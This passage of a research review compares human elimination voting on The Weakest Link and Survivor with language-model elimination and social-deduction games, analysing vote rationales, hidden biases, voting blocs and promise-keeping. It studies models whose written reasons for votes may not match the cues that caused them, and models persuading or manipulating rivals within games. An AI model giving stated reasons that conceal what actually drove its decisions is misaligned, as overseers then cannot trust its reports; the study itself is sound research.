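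They then tried to rule out explanations other than dislike. In the first round of the daily show, men answered 66.7% of questions correctly and women 66.8%, so women were not responding to a real difference in performance. If women had simply been better at judging other women, the model predicts that they would have voted against women more, not less. Women also did not concentrate their votes on the same man more than expected from the other contestants' votes, which counts against a secret agreement among them.

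The test for mistaken beliefs was weaker. Antonovics and colleagues reasoned that people who share an occupation should know better how men and women in it perform, so a bias due to ignorance should shrink in the 13 episodes where all the contestants had the same job. It did not shrink noticeably, but the estimate is so imprecise that the bias could have disappeared in those episodes without the test detecting it. The bias also faded in later rounds, and faster in the weekly show. Antonovics and colleagues take this as a sign that women stopped indulging a preference when it became more costly. It could equally have faded because women were learning that the men were no worse than they were, so dislike is a reasonable explanation of these results but not an established one.

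According to Antonovics and colleagues, Levitt instead counted all the votes a group received and assumed that dislike would stay constant while the strategic incentive reversed. Voters who thought a group was weak would then target it early and spare it late, whereas voters who disliked it would target it throughout. If votes never turn against strong players, the method loses its main way to distinguish dislike from a belief that the group is weak. Counting total votes can also hide a bias that runs in only one direction. The same limitation affects Février and Linnemer's finding that sex had no significant effect on who was eliminated in France, because they examined eliminations, not who voted for whom.

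*Stereotypes and Willingness to Change Them* (Agüero 2008) used the South African version of The Weakest Link to estimate contestants' initial beliefs and how they revised them in response to performance. White evaluators did not begin with overtly negative beliefs about black candidates, but they revised their opinions only of white candidates, while black evaluators revised their opinions of everyone. In the formula above, white voters acted as if *s* were close to zero for black candidates. A strong black player could not easily change their opinion of him by answering well, so a vote against him might look like an attempt to remove a weak player even after his answers had shown that he was not one.

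Contestants also tended to vote against rivals who had voted against them, a pattern that ability cannot explain. In the second round of the American daily show, the odds of a woman voting against a given rival were about four times as high if that rival had already voted against her. This effect was nearly as large as the difference between a rival who answered every question correctly and one who answered none. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy found the same tendency among British contestants. Such votes can be rational, because someone who has tried to remove a player once may well try again, and is a threat to that player at any level of ability. The vote counts don't show whether voters acted out of anger or caution.

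### How far the comparison with models reaches

Most elimination games for language models have no shared pot, so a weak player does not hurt the others by staying. In Survivor, though, contestants begin in teams, and the team that loses a challenge usually has to vote somebody out, so a strong teammate helps keep the whole team safe. Once the teams merge, that benefit disappears and the same player becomes a rival for the individual prize. Murphy, whose Agent Island borrows from the show, cites Karlan (2017) as an example of social scientists using Survivor to study strategic behaviour. Agent Island has neither teams nor challenges, so from the first round the main reasons to spare a strong rival are those that do not depend on a common prize, such as needing an ally or a shield, or lacking the votes to remove them.

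If models also vote out weak players early, the usual explanation from The Weakest Link, that doing so protects the pot, doesn't apply. Coordination is a more plausible explanation. The French contestants kept removing the weakest player even when only three were left and the pot was no longer a good reason to do it. Models could do the same simply because it is easy to agree on voting out a player who gave a poor speech.

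That last vote is the closest human match to a model game, since three players remain, most of the prize is already settled and each would like a weak opponent. Apart from the rule for ties, two differences limit the comparison. First, quiz contestants know their rivals' scores, which help them judge how dangerous each rival would be in the final because it is another quiz. Agent Island has no such scores, and a jury decides its final. Second, quiz contestants reveal their votes to everyone, which makes revenge easy. Agent Island's ballots are secret, so a player seeking revenge could easily pick the wrong target.

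Human contestants also have motives that a model lacks or only imitates. They play for real money, and the British winners took home £2,331 on average. They also know that a large audience is watching, and Antonovics and colleagues suggest that this may have restrained prejudice that they would show in private. Producers choose contestants partly for how they come across on camera, so the results may not hold for people in general. Friendship probably matters less on The Weakest Link, where strangers meet shortly before filming, than on Survivor, where contestants live together for weeks. Survivor is also heavily edited, so researchers who work from the broadcasts see only the conversations that the producers kept, whereas the logs of a model game contain every message.

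Some group bias remains in the model games even when the players' identities are hidden. Murphy found that jurors in Agent Island were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist made by their own developer. The jurors may have preferred a familiar style of argument without recognising where it came from. A similar preference could affect elimination ballots, so a model might vote against a rival because it sounded unfamiliar but write that the rival was a threat.

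## How language models decide who is a threat

When a model votes someone out and writes that the target was a threat, there are three separate facts to establish: the reason the model gave, the cue that caused its vote, and the target's actual strength. A cue caused the vote if changing the cue would have changed the vote. A model could write that P4 is a dangerous strategist, vote against P4 because P4 spoke first, and be wrong about P4's strength.

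*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reproduces a game in which a player's vote contradicted its messages. The game, Mini-Mafia, has four players, one of whom, the mafioso, is secretly the enemy of the rest. On the only night, a villager dies and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The three surviving players then talk for two rounds and vote. In this game, the detective, Diana, named Bob as the mafioso. Alice, the remaining villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, thought Bob's reply sounded defensive and told the others she was leaning toward believing Diana. Alice then voted against Diana, and Bob won. The model may have changed its mind, or it may have written the name of the player it trusted instead of the one it suspected.

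A model gives a reason for its vote even when it could easily have voted for someone else. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved games of Werewolf at the start of each day and reran the day with nothing changed. About 14% of the votes changed. A model that switched targets would presumably have explained its new vote as fluently as the old one.

A model's stated beliefs can help predict its decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models transcripts of Werewolf games, along with medical and scientific cases, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked how likely it was that a certain player was the werewolf, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. For highly capable models, the answers about likelihood predicted the decisions well. Given two cases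 in which a model decided differently, the predictions usually ranked them correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

Asking a model for numerical estimates of its beliefs before it votes is better supported than trusting a free-form reason attached to its ballot. A researcher could privately ask each player for its chance of beating each rival in the final, then check whether it votes against the rivals it expects to lose to. The published games include players' reasons but not these estimates.

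### The reasons in the Elimination Game

Every player in the Elimination Game must give a brief reason for its vote. Mazur groups these reasons by victim and publishes a short summary for some of the models. The summaries are apparently machine-written and cover models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. They also include no counts, so a reason given by two voters may look as important as one given by fifty.

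Five of the summaries concern players who left in the first round, when nobody had a record to judge. These summaries repeatedly mention early alliance-building. Voters thought Llama 3.3 70B's interest in alliances could become dangerous later, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash was assertive enough to destabilise the game. But Qwen QwQ-32B left partly because it was too cautious about alliances, and Amazon Nova Pro because some voters found its efforts to build trust manipulative. Some voters also found Llama's messages too vague, and some found Mistral Small 3's messages generic or too similar to everyone else's.

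Any player would find it hard to avoid all of these faults, because voters may call a player a threat for proposing an alliance or a false collaborator for holding back. Most players also sound alike at the start. Gemini 2.0 Pro complained in one message that everyone was saying the same things about adaptability, strategic thinking and balance. If nearly everyone proposes alliances in round one, voters can cite alliance-building against whichever player is eliminated. Testing whether alliance-building draws votes against a player would require comparing the victims' messages with the survivors', and the summaries cover only the victims.

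Mazur's overall summaries, which are not limited to the first round, more often mention influence over other players, and sometimes mention a close tie to one partner. The table lists them with each model's rank among the 24 models Mazur ranked.

| Model | Place | Reasons in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3rd | Influential alliances; too direct, adaptable or unpredictable |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5th | Strong play, alliance-building, adaptability; too calculating |
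| GPT-4o mini | 17th | Isolated, or else forming strong alliances; a low-risk vote |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 23rd | Adaptability, strong alliances, manipulation |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24th | Aggressive questioning, alliance-building, a close partner |

Nobody could work out the models' ranking from the reasons voters gave, because they described the two lowest-placed models as strategic threats in almost the same terms as two of the best. The ranking is a flawed measure of threat, though, because it depends on how long each model lasts. A model that alarms other players and is eliminated early ranks low, even if it would have been hard to beat in the final. Mazur also charts how often each model wins after reaching the last two, which is a closer measure of the threat a model poses in the final.

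One reason some players voted against GPT-4o mini was that they considered it a safe choice that would not make them strong enemies, which is nearly the opposite of removing a threat. DeepSeek R1 used similar reasoning in a message. It agreed with a partner that P1 and P5 could become a bloc, but warned that targeting them early might bring retaliation, and suggested starting with quieter players. A model can evidently identify the more dangerous rivals and still decide to vote against someone else.

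Players also use the word "threat" to recruit votes. In another message, DeepSeek R1 proposed telling two other players that P8 was a danger so that they would join the vote against it. If they did, and called P8 a threat in their rationales, that would show that the campaign had worked but not that P8 was strong. Mazur picked these messages because they were entertaining, so they don't show how common such tactics are.

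### The reasons in Agent Island

Murphy quotes players' rationales from one Agent Island game. By their own accounts, players in the early rounds mostly voted against those who gave weak or evasive speeches. XTFR and ZJLW said they voted against WGWF in round one because it added little of substance. QSZX said it voted against HQKM twice because HQKM was evasive and didn't specify its alliances. This resembles the quiz contestants' habit of settling on the weakest player, except that these players judged weakness by speeches instead of answers.

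The three voters who eliminated QSZX in round three gave a different reason. QSZX had accused PXBB and XTFR of coordinating, and the voters treated the accusation itself as the offence. PXBB wrote that such talk encouraged suspicion and risked splitting the vote. But PXBB had already told the group that it and XTFR had agreed to treat this kind of talk as a warning sign, and both had objected to it from QSZX in round two, so their rule applied to QSZX before it gave its speech. Their written reason may be accurate, but it omits the more important fact that they had agreed on it together. ZJLW came closest to admitting this when its rationale mentioned a preference, coordinated after the speeches, for voting out QSZX ahead of FDDZ.

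FDDZ's vote against ZJLW has the most openly strategic rationale of the five. FDDZ ruled out QSZX because of their pact and hesitated over PXBB because an earlier understanding might still apply, whereas ZJLW had offered it no protection. FDDZ seems to have been sincere about its reason, but it was probably wrong to think that ZJLW had voted against QSZX in round two. Six players voted in that round, and XTFR and PXBB both said they had voted against QSZX. If QSZX received three votes, as it told the group, then HQKM, who left, must have received the other three. HQKM could not vote for itself, so those votes came from QSZX, FDDZ and ZJLW, and HQKM cast the third vote against QSZX.

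In the five rationales from round three, no player wrote that the target would be hard to beat in front of the jury. PXBB, who later won the game, received no votes in that round. PXBB later told the jurors that "jury threat" talk had not influenced its vote in the last elimination, but it was asking them for the prize at the time, so it had an obvious reason to present its votes as principled. Players should have less reason to do this in their ballot rationales, which are private, but they use the same language there as in their speeches.

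### Whether the strongest players are removed

In Agent Island, opponents failed to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from winning far more often than average. It won 68 of its 152 games, or about 45%, while an average seat wins one game in seven, or about 14%. GPT-5.2 won 77 of 249 and GPT-5.3-codex 69 of 249, both around twice the average. If models were good at finding and removing the strongest player, no model should win very often.

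The jury could account for part of GPT-5.5's 45% win rate, but not all of it. A player has to survive five votes to reach the final and have a chance of winning, so GPT-5.5 reached the final in at least 45% of its games. If everyone voted at random, a player would reach the final in two games out of seven, or 29%. GPT-5.5's opponents therefore voted it out less often than random voters would have. If it won three finals in four, it reached the final in about 60% of its games.

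This is very different from the truel and the worked example, where the strongest player had the worst chance of winning. But the players in both cases knew who was strongest.

The test has a weakness, however, because it measures skill only by wins. Murphy estimates each model's skill using a formula in which a player's chance of winning is its own skill divided by the total skill of all seven players. With a skill of 5.64, GPT-5.5 would win about 48% of games against six opponents with a skill of 1. But a model that would win nearly every final would still have few wins and a low skill rating if its opponents always removed it in the second round. The win shares therefore show that opponents failed to stop the player with the best record, but opponents may still remove other players who would be dangerous in a final.

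He et al. provide a second, less certain case. GPT-5-mini was clearly the highest-rated of ten models in their two elimination games, although ratings based on only two games are not very reliable. Luck matters a great deal in these games. When the researchers replayed Survivor with the same models in the same seats, the winner changed 73% of the time, compared with the 83% expected if all six players had an equal chance of winning. With so little separating the players, a rival's conduct over a few rounds may reveal little about its strength, and a voter may gain little from removing the strongest rival.

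The simplest explanation for GPT-5.5's record is that its opponents didn't identify it. Even a model with information about GPT-5.5's reputation would have had to recognise its style to use that information.

Another possibility is that opponents could not see GPT-5.5's strength in time to eliminate it. A finalist wins partly by addressing the jury well, and nobody hears that speech until the eliminations are over. This might explain why opponents did not target GPT-5.5 more than others, but not why they targeted it less than chance would predict.

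GPT-5.5 may also have talked its way out of danger. Its rivals might have recognised the threat but accepted its offers or followed its suggestion to vote for someone else. Tests by He and colleagues provide some support for this from another model, GPT-5-mini. After it first called for a particular player to be voted out, 74% of the other players' ballots went to that player.

GPT-5.5's skill may instead lie in not looking dangerous. In the Elimination Game rationales, conspicuous alliance-building seems to attract complaints, so a strong player might do better by making its arrangements quietly. The private messages could help distinguish this from persuasion. Rivals should discuss voting against GPT-5.5 and then not do so if it is persuading them, but should rarely mention it as a target if it simply looks harmless. Other OpenAI models on the jury may also have helped, but Murphy measured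 their preference only in the final vote.

The same pattern is weaker in Mazur's games, where the best models tended to last only somewhat longer than the worst. GPT-4.5 Preview ranked first with 0.62 points per game, and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked last with 0.38. If each place gained is worth a seventh of a point, which fits the published totals, their average finishes were about 3.7 and 5.4 out of eight, a gap of less than two places.

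### Experiments that change one cue

Neither rationales nor win shares identify the cue that voters respond to. To find it, researchers must change one thing about a player and see whether the votes change. Most of the available tests come from hidden-role games, where the voter is looking for a secret enemy. These tests can show that models respond to irrelevant features, but not how large the effect would be in an elimination game. It could be larger, because voters have no hidden fact to find and less evidence to outweigh a superficial impression, or smaller, because a pact may settle a player's vote before the speeches.

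Players' names seem to make a small difference. Across 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia between ten models, players called Bob won 55.96% of the time and players called Diana 53.76%, a gap of 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.68. Costa and Vicente interpret this as the models trusting some names more than others. They also report a mild advantage for male names, but that gap is only 0.4 points, smaller than its margin of error, and Alice did better than Charlie.

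The order of speaking matters more. The mafioso won 35% of games overall, but 41% when it spoke last and 28% when the detective did. The villager, who has nobody to accuse at the start and mostly has to choose between the other two, gained nothing from speaking last. The advantage may not come only from a bias toward the latest message, since the last speaker can answer every accusation and nobody can reply before the vote. Having the last word does not guarantee a win against three players with an agreement. In Agent Island, QSZX spoke after both of the players it accused and still lost.

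Earlier work also found that position affected models' choices. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models playing a game about finding a spy tended to vote against players who had spoken early. The order of the options also affected their votes. They chose the first of four options 43.4% of the time and the second only 6.6%, compared with 25% each in an even split. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) describes a plain language-model agent that was biased toward killing Player 0 when the best strategy was to spread its choice almost evenly. These are old models, and newer ones may have less of this bias.

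Agent Island randomises the speaking order, which stops such biases from consistently favouring one model, but they can still decide individual ballots. If a voter picks the first name on a list and then has to give a reason, the reason will still be about strategy.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that name and position biases are not very powerful in Survivor. They removed only the discussion from the game. With discussion, 78% of ballots named the player who left. Without it, 62% did, not far above the 55% expected from random voting. If all the models were biased against the same name or seat, they would have agreed more often than that without discussion. Different models could still have different biases, which would cancel out in this measure. But most of the agreement above chance appears to come from the discussion.

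Li and colleagues separated the style of conversation from its content. In their version of Werewolf, seven copies of a DeepSeek model played 30 games. They then replayed each day, rewriting one player's messages in simpler or richer language, or in more or less polite language. They kept the claims and reasons the same as far as possible, and compared the results with replays in which they changed nothing.

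Making a speaker's language simpler or richer did not affect how reliable the other players thought the speaker was. Each change altered about four percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but only about two points more than an unchanged replay. No effect on votes remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Speakers using simpler language received 0.09 more votes a day, on top of an average of about one, but were no more likely to leave the game. The politeness test is harder to interpret because the most indirect versions often lost the original meaning.

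The Elimination Game voters who complained about vague and generic messages may therefore have been responding to what the messages left out. A vague promise gives less information about whom the speaker will vote for, however well it is worded. But the experiment used a single model, and a group of different models might be more sensitive to one another's style.

Talking a lot may also attract votes. In *Time to Talk* (2025), people played Mafia with one language model among them, and the player who sent the most messages was voted out much more often than the others. Most voters were human, however, and nobody controlled how much each player talked, so suspicion may have caused the talking, since suspected players have to defend themselves. The Elimination Game limits each public statement to 80 words, which leaves less room for such an effect, although one Claude model remarked that P4's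 longer message suggested someone trying too hard to please everyone.

### What changes when players know each other's identity

Hidden names are the leading explanation for GPT-5.5's success, and revealing the names would test it. The website Opper has asked groups of well-known models, under their own names, whom they would vote out. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Kimi K2.5 voted against GPT as the most established model and so the biggest long-term threat. In another Opper poll, Grok voted against ChatGPT because it had the largest user base. Being established or having many users would not help a player survive a vote, but players in Agent Island who voted on this basis would have targeted OpenAI, which made the game's three highest-rated models.

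Other models in these polls voted to keep the strongest players. One voted against Grok as the weakest, on the grounds that the best all-round performers should be preserved for later rounds. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a model rejected a vote against GPT as premature and favored removing Grok, whose provocative manner might disrupt alliances. Gemini chose Grok in the eight-model poll as a single name that everyone could agree on, and did not claim that Grok was dangerous.

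Several models also followed votes that others had already cast. In another Opper debate, three models voted against GPT, and a fourth abandoned its own choice to join the majority. In a five-model poll by Opper, the players voted out Claude partly because somebody had voted against it in the previous round. Targeting a player for this reason can be sensible, because past votes can make a player easier to remove regardless of its strength. In the Elimination Game, if a second vote also ends in a tie, the player with more votes from earlier rounds leaves. Each Opper result comes from a single run in which the models did not play a full game. The results show that revealing names gives models new reasons for their votes, but not which reason would usually prevail.

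*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested labels much more thoroughly, with 50 runs of each version. The researchers looked at which players in the paper's cooperative removal game tended to adopt the targets that others sent them. They then scored how closely the resulting groups matched the model families, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels, and between 0.55 and 0.76 with true labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that models saw false ones, the groups matched the false labels almost as closely.

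The label itself must have affected whose suggestions the models accepted, since the underlying models stayed the same. The scores measure only agreement, so they do not show that models voted against other families. But a voter influenced by labels in this way could still remove an outsider without estimating that player's strength.

### A test that the public logs would allow

Agent Island's logs record the model behind every player, which the players could not see. They also contain the private conversations, speeches, votes and rationales. A full game has 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 25 elimination ballots, so 999 games should provide nearly 25,000 ballots, minus any the engine could not read. That is enough to estimate what makes a player a target.

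A suitable method is a conditional logit, a regression for choices among several options. It gives every legal target a score and assumes that higher-scoring targets are more likely to receive the vote:

chance that voter *i* names *j* = exp(score of *j* for *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all of *i*'s legal targets

score of *j* for *i* = *a* × strength of *j* + *b* × visible behaviour of *j* + *c* × ties between *i* and *j*

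The measure of strength should come from other games, preferably from how often *j*'s model wins after reaching the final, because its overall win rate already depends on avoiding votes. Visible behaviour would include the length and position of *j*'s speech, any accusations it made, and what others knew about earlier votes against it. Ties would include private conversations, no-vote pacts, and whether one of *i*'s partners had proposed voting against *j*. In practice, each of these would need its own coefficient.

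If *a* is positive when strength is the only factor but falls to zero once behaviour is included, voters are reacting to how strong players tend to behave. If *a* is negative, strong players are avoiding votes, as GPT-5.5's record suggests. The theory also predicts that *a* will be highest with three players left. With four left, it will be lower for the second-strongest player, who needs a shield.

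No published analysis appears to have done this. Murphy's regression concerns jurors and finalists from the same developer, and Murphy leaves collaborating groups and distinctive playing styles for later work. The Elimination Game logs are also available, but *A Game of Bots* uses them more casually, suggesting drawing 100 random messages and asking a language model to pick the three scariest.

Even a good regression would struggle to show how relationships between players affect who is judged a threat. A voter may avoid making a pact with someone because it already considers that player a threat, so the missing pact would be a result of the judgement and not its cause. To address this, a researcher could save a game just before a vote, swap two players' names or remove one accusation, and run the vote again. The researcher would also need to rerun the vote with nothing changed, since about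 14% of votes in Werewolf changed even then. Detecting a rise from 14% to 19% with 80% probability would take roughly 900 votes in each condition, and more if votes within the same game tend to change together.

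## How voting blocs form and agree on a target

Each model has only one vote, so to eliminate a dangerous rival it usually needs other players to vote against the same rival. A no-vote pact doesn't ensure this, because each partner can vote against anyone outside the pact. If two partners also agree on a target, they cast two votes against the same player that round, but they become a voting bloc only if they keep voting together in later rounds.

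A pact can look like a bloc to someone who sees only the ballots, especially late in the game. Suppose two of *n* players keep a pact not to vote for each other and otherwise vote at random. Each chooses from the same *n* − 2 others, so they name the same player with probability 1/(*n* − 2). That is 20% with seven players left, 50% with four, and 100% with three, when there is only one other player to vote for.

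The game that Murphy excerpts contains a pair like this. In their closing speeches, XTFR and PXBB each listed all five of their votes, and the lists match from the second round on. Both voted against QSZX twice, then FDDZ, then ZJLW. Two players voting at random would match in all four of those rounds about once in 600 games, or once in 24 if they had agreed only not to vote against each other. XTFR and ZJLW had agreed in the first round to choose targets together, but their votes matched in at most three of the five rounds. PXBB, who denied belonging to a bloc, therefore voted with XTFR more consistently than ZJLW did. XTFR and PXBB may not have agreed on every target in advance, since they had announced the same standard for judging speeches and could have applied it separately.

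### How few votes can decide a round

Agent Island uses a plurality rule, so the player with the most votes leaves, however few that is. A bloc can eliminate its target by casting more votes against that player than anyone else receives. With seven players left, two votes are enough if the other five players all name different people.

In Dead Last, a player is eliminated only if more than half the ballots name that player. He and colleagues chose this rule so that players would have to build a coalition to eliminate anyone. The table compares the two rules in a seven-player game, assuming that everyone outside the bloc votes at random and that a random draw settles ties.

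| Ballots the bloc puts on its target | Target leaves if the most ballots decide | Target leaves if more than half are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 4% |
| 2 | 70% | 13% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The difference comes from whether a bloc needs outside votes. Under the majority rule, a bloc of three needs a fourth ballot from one of the three outsiders who are not the target. Each names the target with probability 1/6, so the bloc succeeds with probability 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. Under the plurality rule, the bloc needs no outside votes and can fail only if at least three of the four outside ballots name the same other player, which is rare.

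This advantage lasts only while the opponents are disorganised. Four outsiders who agree on a name will beat a bloc of three under either rule, so a bloc needs more than half the ballots to be certain of winning. Its members also have to agree on a target, because four players who split their votes two and two can lose to three who vote together. The majority rule is hardest to satisfy near the end of Dead Last. With four players left, a removal takes three ballots, and since players don't vote against themselves, everyone except the target has to agree.

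A well-known human example comes from the first American season of Survivor. When the two teams merged, ten contestants remained, and four of them had formed an alliance. All four voted against Gretchen Cordy, and she was eliminated because the other six contestants scattered their votes. Four votes would not have been enough to eliminate anyone under the majority rule.

We can't tell from one vote how large human alliances usually are or how reliably their members vote together. Measuring this across many seasons would require identifying allies by something other than their votes, since alliances identified by shared votes would look cohesive by definition. The show's heavy editing makes it difficult to identify allies in other ways.

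### From a private approach to a ballot

Agent Island's players talk privately before they hear the speeches, so in the first round ZJLW and XTFR could agree only on a rule for choosing a target, the "weakest pitch", and not on a particular player. ZJLW also promised to compare notes after the speeches, but they had no chance to do so because the game goes straight from the speeches to the vote.

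Two honest partners can disagree about whom a rule of this kind picks out. By the third round, PXBB and XTFR had agreed on a more precise rule, which treated it as a warning sign when a player dwelt on who had disclosed which partnerships. Both stated the rule in their speeches. QSZX, who spoke last, then accused the two of coordinating. Anyone who had heard the earlier speeches could tell that the rule picked out QSZX, so the partners did not need to confer privately again.

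The speeches helped partners coordinate and gave outsiders a respectable reason to join them. Three of the five speakers in that round, PXBB, XTFR and ZJLW, openly warned of split votes or ties. PXBB said it would make its leanings clear so players could converge. But such signals can also expose a bloc, and QSZX noticed the matching phrases.

The rules for private talk also limit how fast a bloc can grow. Each player in Agent Island starts one private conversation per round, so seven players hold at most seven conversations among 21 possible pairs. The conversations take place one after another, so a player can pass on an earlier agreement in a later conversation. In the Elimination Game, where pairs talk just before voting, two partners can easily settle on a name, but a third partner has to learn it from a public statement or guess it from earlier rounds.

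### Several pacts do not make a bloc

By the third round of Murphy's game, the players had made enough no-vote pacts to connect all five of them. The table lists these pacts, reconstructed from the speeches and the written reasons for votes. A question mark means a player was unsure whether the pact still applied.

| Player | Had promised to spare | Could still vote against | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
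| ZJLW | XTFR | PXBB, QSZX, FDDZ | QSZX |
| XTFR | ZJLW, PXBB | QSZX, FDDZ | QSZX |
| PXBB | XTFR, QSZX, FDDZ (?) | ZJLW | QSZX |
| QSZX | PXBB, FDDZ | XTFR, ZJLW | XTFR |
| FDDZ | QSZX, PXBB (?) | XTFR, ZJLW | ZJLW |

The pacts linked five players in a chain, from ZJLW through XTFR, PXBB and QSZX to FDDZ, but the five were not a bloc. In each pact, two players agreed not to vote against each other but did not agree on a target. QSZX and FDDZ had kept their pact since the first round, but in the third they voted against different players, so neither helped the other.

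PXBB was in the middle of the chain and gained the most from this arrangement. XTFR and ZJLW could both vote against QSZX or FDDZ, who could do the same to them, so PXBB could decide between the two sides. If PXBB had kept its promises and voted against ZJLW, ZJLW and QSZX would have tied with two votes each. If QSZX had also voted against ZJLW, ZJLW would have been eliminated by three votes to two.

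Overlapping pacts protect a player from several others, but a player can make too many. Everyone has to vote against someone, so a player who has promised to spare everybody must break a promise at the next vote. PXBB was close to that point. This may explain why PXBB and XTFR described their pacts as "guardrails" with exceptions for evasive or disruptive behaviour, since an exception lets a player vote against a partner and still claim to have kept its word.

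### What happens after a call for votes

Instead of approaching others privately, a player can simply ask them to vote out a named player. A study by He and colleagues examined these joint vote calls in 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last. After a call, 65% of the other players' ballots went to the named player, compared with 24% if they had voted at random. GPT-5-mini had the best record. After its first call against a player, 74% of the other players' ballots went to that player, who was eliminated 69% of the time. With four to six players remaining, a player chosen at random would be eliminated between 17% and 25% of the time.

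The language model Qwen3.8-27B labelled the 4,769 speeches in the games. For each speech, it had the rules, the phase of the game and the list of players, but not the whole conversation. It marked calls for a joint vote on a named target and, separately, declarations of alliance with a named player. He et al. compared its labels with those of another language model and of a simple program that matched fixed sentence patterns. The share of callers who then voted for the target they had named varied by no more than two percentage points across the three sets of labels. The researchers also checked by hand 40 labels that the program had missed and confirmed 34. Labels with that error rate are accurate enough to support a gap as wide as 65% against 24%.

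Among the labelled statements that He and colleagues could check against a later ballot, 1,898 were calls for a joint vote and 796 were declarations of alliance. GPT-5-mini made 322 of the declarations. The other nine models called for joint votes more than three times as often as they declared alliances, so they seem to have relied mainly on agreements for a single round.

It is much harder to tell how many votes a call caused than how many followed it. If a player has just given a hostile speech, several others may decide to vote against that player before anyone calls for it. A call made then would look very persuasive even if it changed nothing. Calls can also follow existing support, since a model may repeat the name that already has the most. He and colleagues report that strong models switch to another player's call once their own loses support, which suggests that they track where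 the votes are going.

GPT-5-mini's record has the same ambiguity, because counting only its first call against a player removes its own repetitions, but another player may already have proposed the name. A useful check would be to count only the first call anyone makes in a round. A stronger check would be to replay the discussion with a different name in the call and see whether the votes move to that name.

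In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu analysed 90,720 four-player games in which one player had secretly received a different word from the rest. Players who were more central in the network of votes had more efficient coalitions, with a correlation of about 0.87. This could mean that central players lead the others, or that they are good at joining the side that is about to win.

### Voting without discussion

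A more direct test of discussion comes from 90 games of Survivor that He and colleagues replayed without it, with the same models in the same seats. The share of ballots naming the player who left fell from 78% to 62%, compared with 55% in their simulation of random voting. That 55% may seem high for a game that starts with six players.

Random voting scores well on this measure because the engine removes whoever receives the most ballots, so votes that cluster by chance count as agreement. With four players voting at random, each receives a quarter of the ballots on average, but the one who leaves receives about half. The same effect explains the first row of the table for seven players, where a single voter's target leaves 35% of the time, although any given player has only a 14% chance of leaving.

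Averaged over every possible set of ballots, agreement by chance is 39% with six players, 45% with five and 51% with four, or about 45% overall. The simulated baseline of 55% is higher, perhaps because the random players sometimes cast no valid vote, which would leave fewer ballots to split between targets. Letting the models talk increased agreement by 16 percentage points. That is about 70% of the 23 points by which they beat the simulated baseline, but only about half of the 33 points by which they beat the calculated one.

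Part of that increase could have come from the models' own reasoning, since a model that writes a speech also thinks through its vote. He and colleagues tested this in Werewolf but not in Survivor. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion and 73% without it. They still won 69% when each player wrote private reasoning instead of a speech, so the villagers had benefited mainly from hearing one another.

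Discussion mattered even more in the final of Dead Last, where three players must propose the same division of 100 points. Their proposals matched in 40% of games with discussion and 2% without. All three players have to agree in the final, whereas a vote can succeed when only some of them do. The obvious choice, an equal split, is also slightly awkward because 100 is not divisible by three.

Models that play Survivor without talking have little to base their votes on except earlier votes, and in the first round there are none. Contestants on The Weakest Link also cannot confer before voting, but they have all just heard who answered badly.

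### When two thirds of the players must agree

Players may fail to agree on a target because their interests conflict. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* removes this cause by using a game that the players win or lose together. The game starts with 9, 12 or 25 players, and removing one requires about two thirds of the votes (eight with 12 players, 16 with 25). The group wins if it shrinks to a set size, between two and five players depending on the version, within 20 rounds, or 30 for the largest groups.

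Players can coordinate only slowly because each sends one message per round to two others, who receive it in the next round, though everyone sees the previous round's vote count. In one game with 12 players, agent_10 opened by asking its two contacts to vote against agent_2 and pointed out that they would need eight votes. Agent_8 independently proposed the same target to two players. Agent_5 told its contacts that they should agree on targets in the next round, but it didn't propose any.

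Groups won less often when the players saw labels for one another's model family, whether the labels were true or false.

| Players at the start | Groups that won with no labels | With false labels | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| 12 | 82.5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Agreement was difficult even without labels. Groups of nine always won, but they took 12 rounds on average to remove six or seven members, so they removed nobody in nearly half of their rounds. Groups of 25 had to remove at least 20 members in 30 rounds and almost always ran out of time.

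Labels made things worse because players mostly took suggestions from others with the same label. The researchers measured how often a player's next vote matched the target another player had proposed to it, counting pairs who never communicated as zero. With true labels, this rate averaged three to nearly five times as high for pairs who shared a label as for other pairs. Neutral labels such as "teal" and "coral" also split the groups, so the split did not depend on what the models knew about each family's reputation.

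The voting rule helps explain why these factions were so damaging. Twelve players with four labels form groups of three, and removing a player takes eight votes, so at least three of the four groups have to agree on a target. Factions can therefore deadlock the vote under this rule, whereas under Agent Island's plurality rule a single group could often have removed its target alone.

Fu found something similar in the hidden-word game, where players who knew the teams coordinated worse than players who did not. Knowing the teams seems to make it easier to find a few partners but harder to bring a whole group together. In an elimination game with a single winner, a player may need only a few partners for the next vote, but it will eventually have to compete with them.

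## Whether players vote as they promised

A voting bloc works only if its members vote as they promised. To measure how often they do, a researcher has to turn talk of trust and alliances into promises that can be checked against a single ballot. Each such promise has a speaker, an intended beneficiary, a round it covers, and a vote it requires or forbids.

In the first round of Murphy's Agent Island game, ZJLW promised not to vote against XTFR that round. A promise to help vote out a named player is much harder to keep by chance, because it requires one particular vote. With seven players left, a voter choosing at random among the other six would keep the first kind of promise five times in six and the second kind only one time in six. Each kind therefore needs its own rate of promises kept and its own chance rate.

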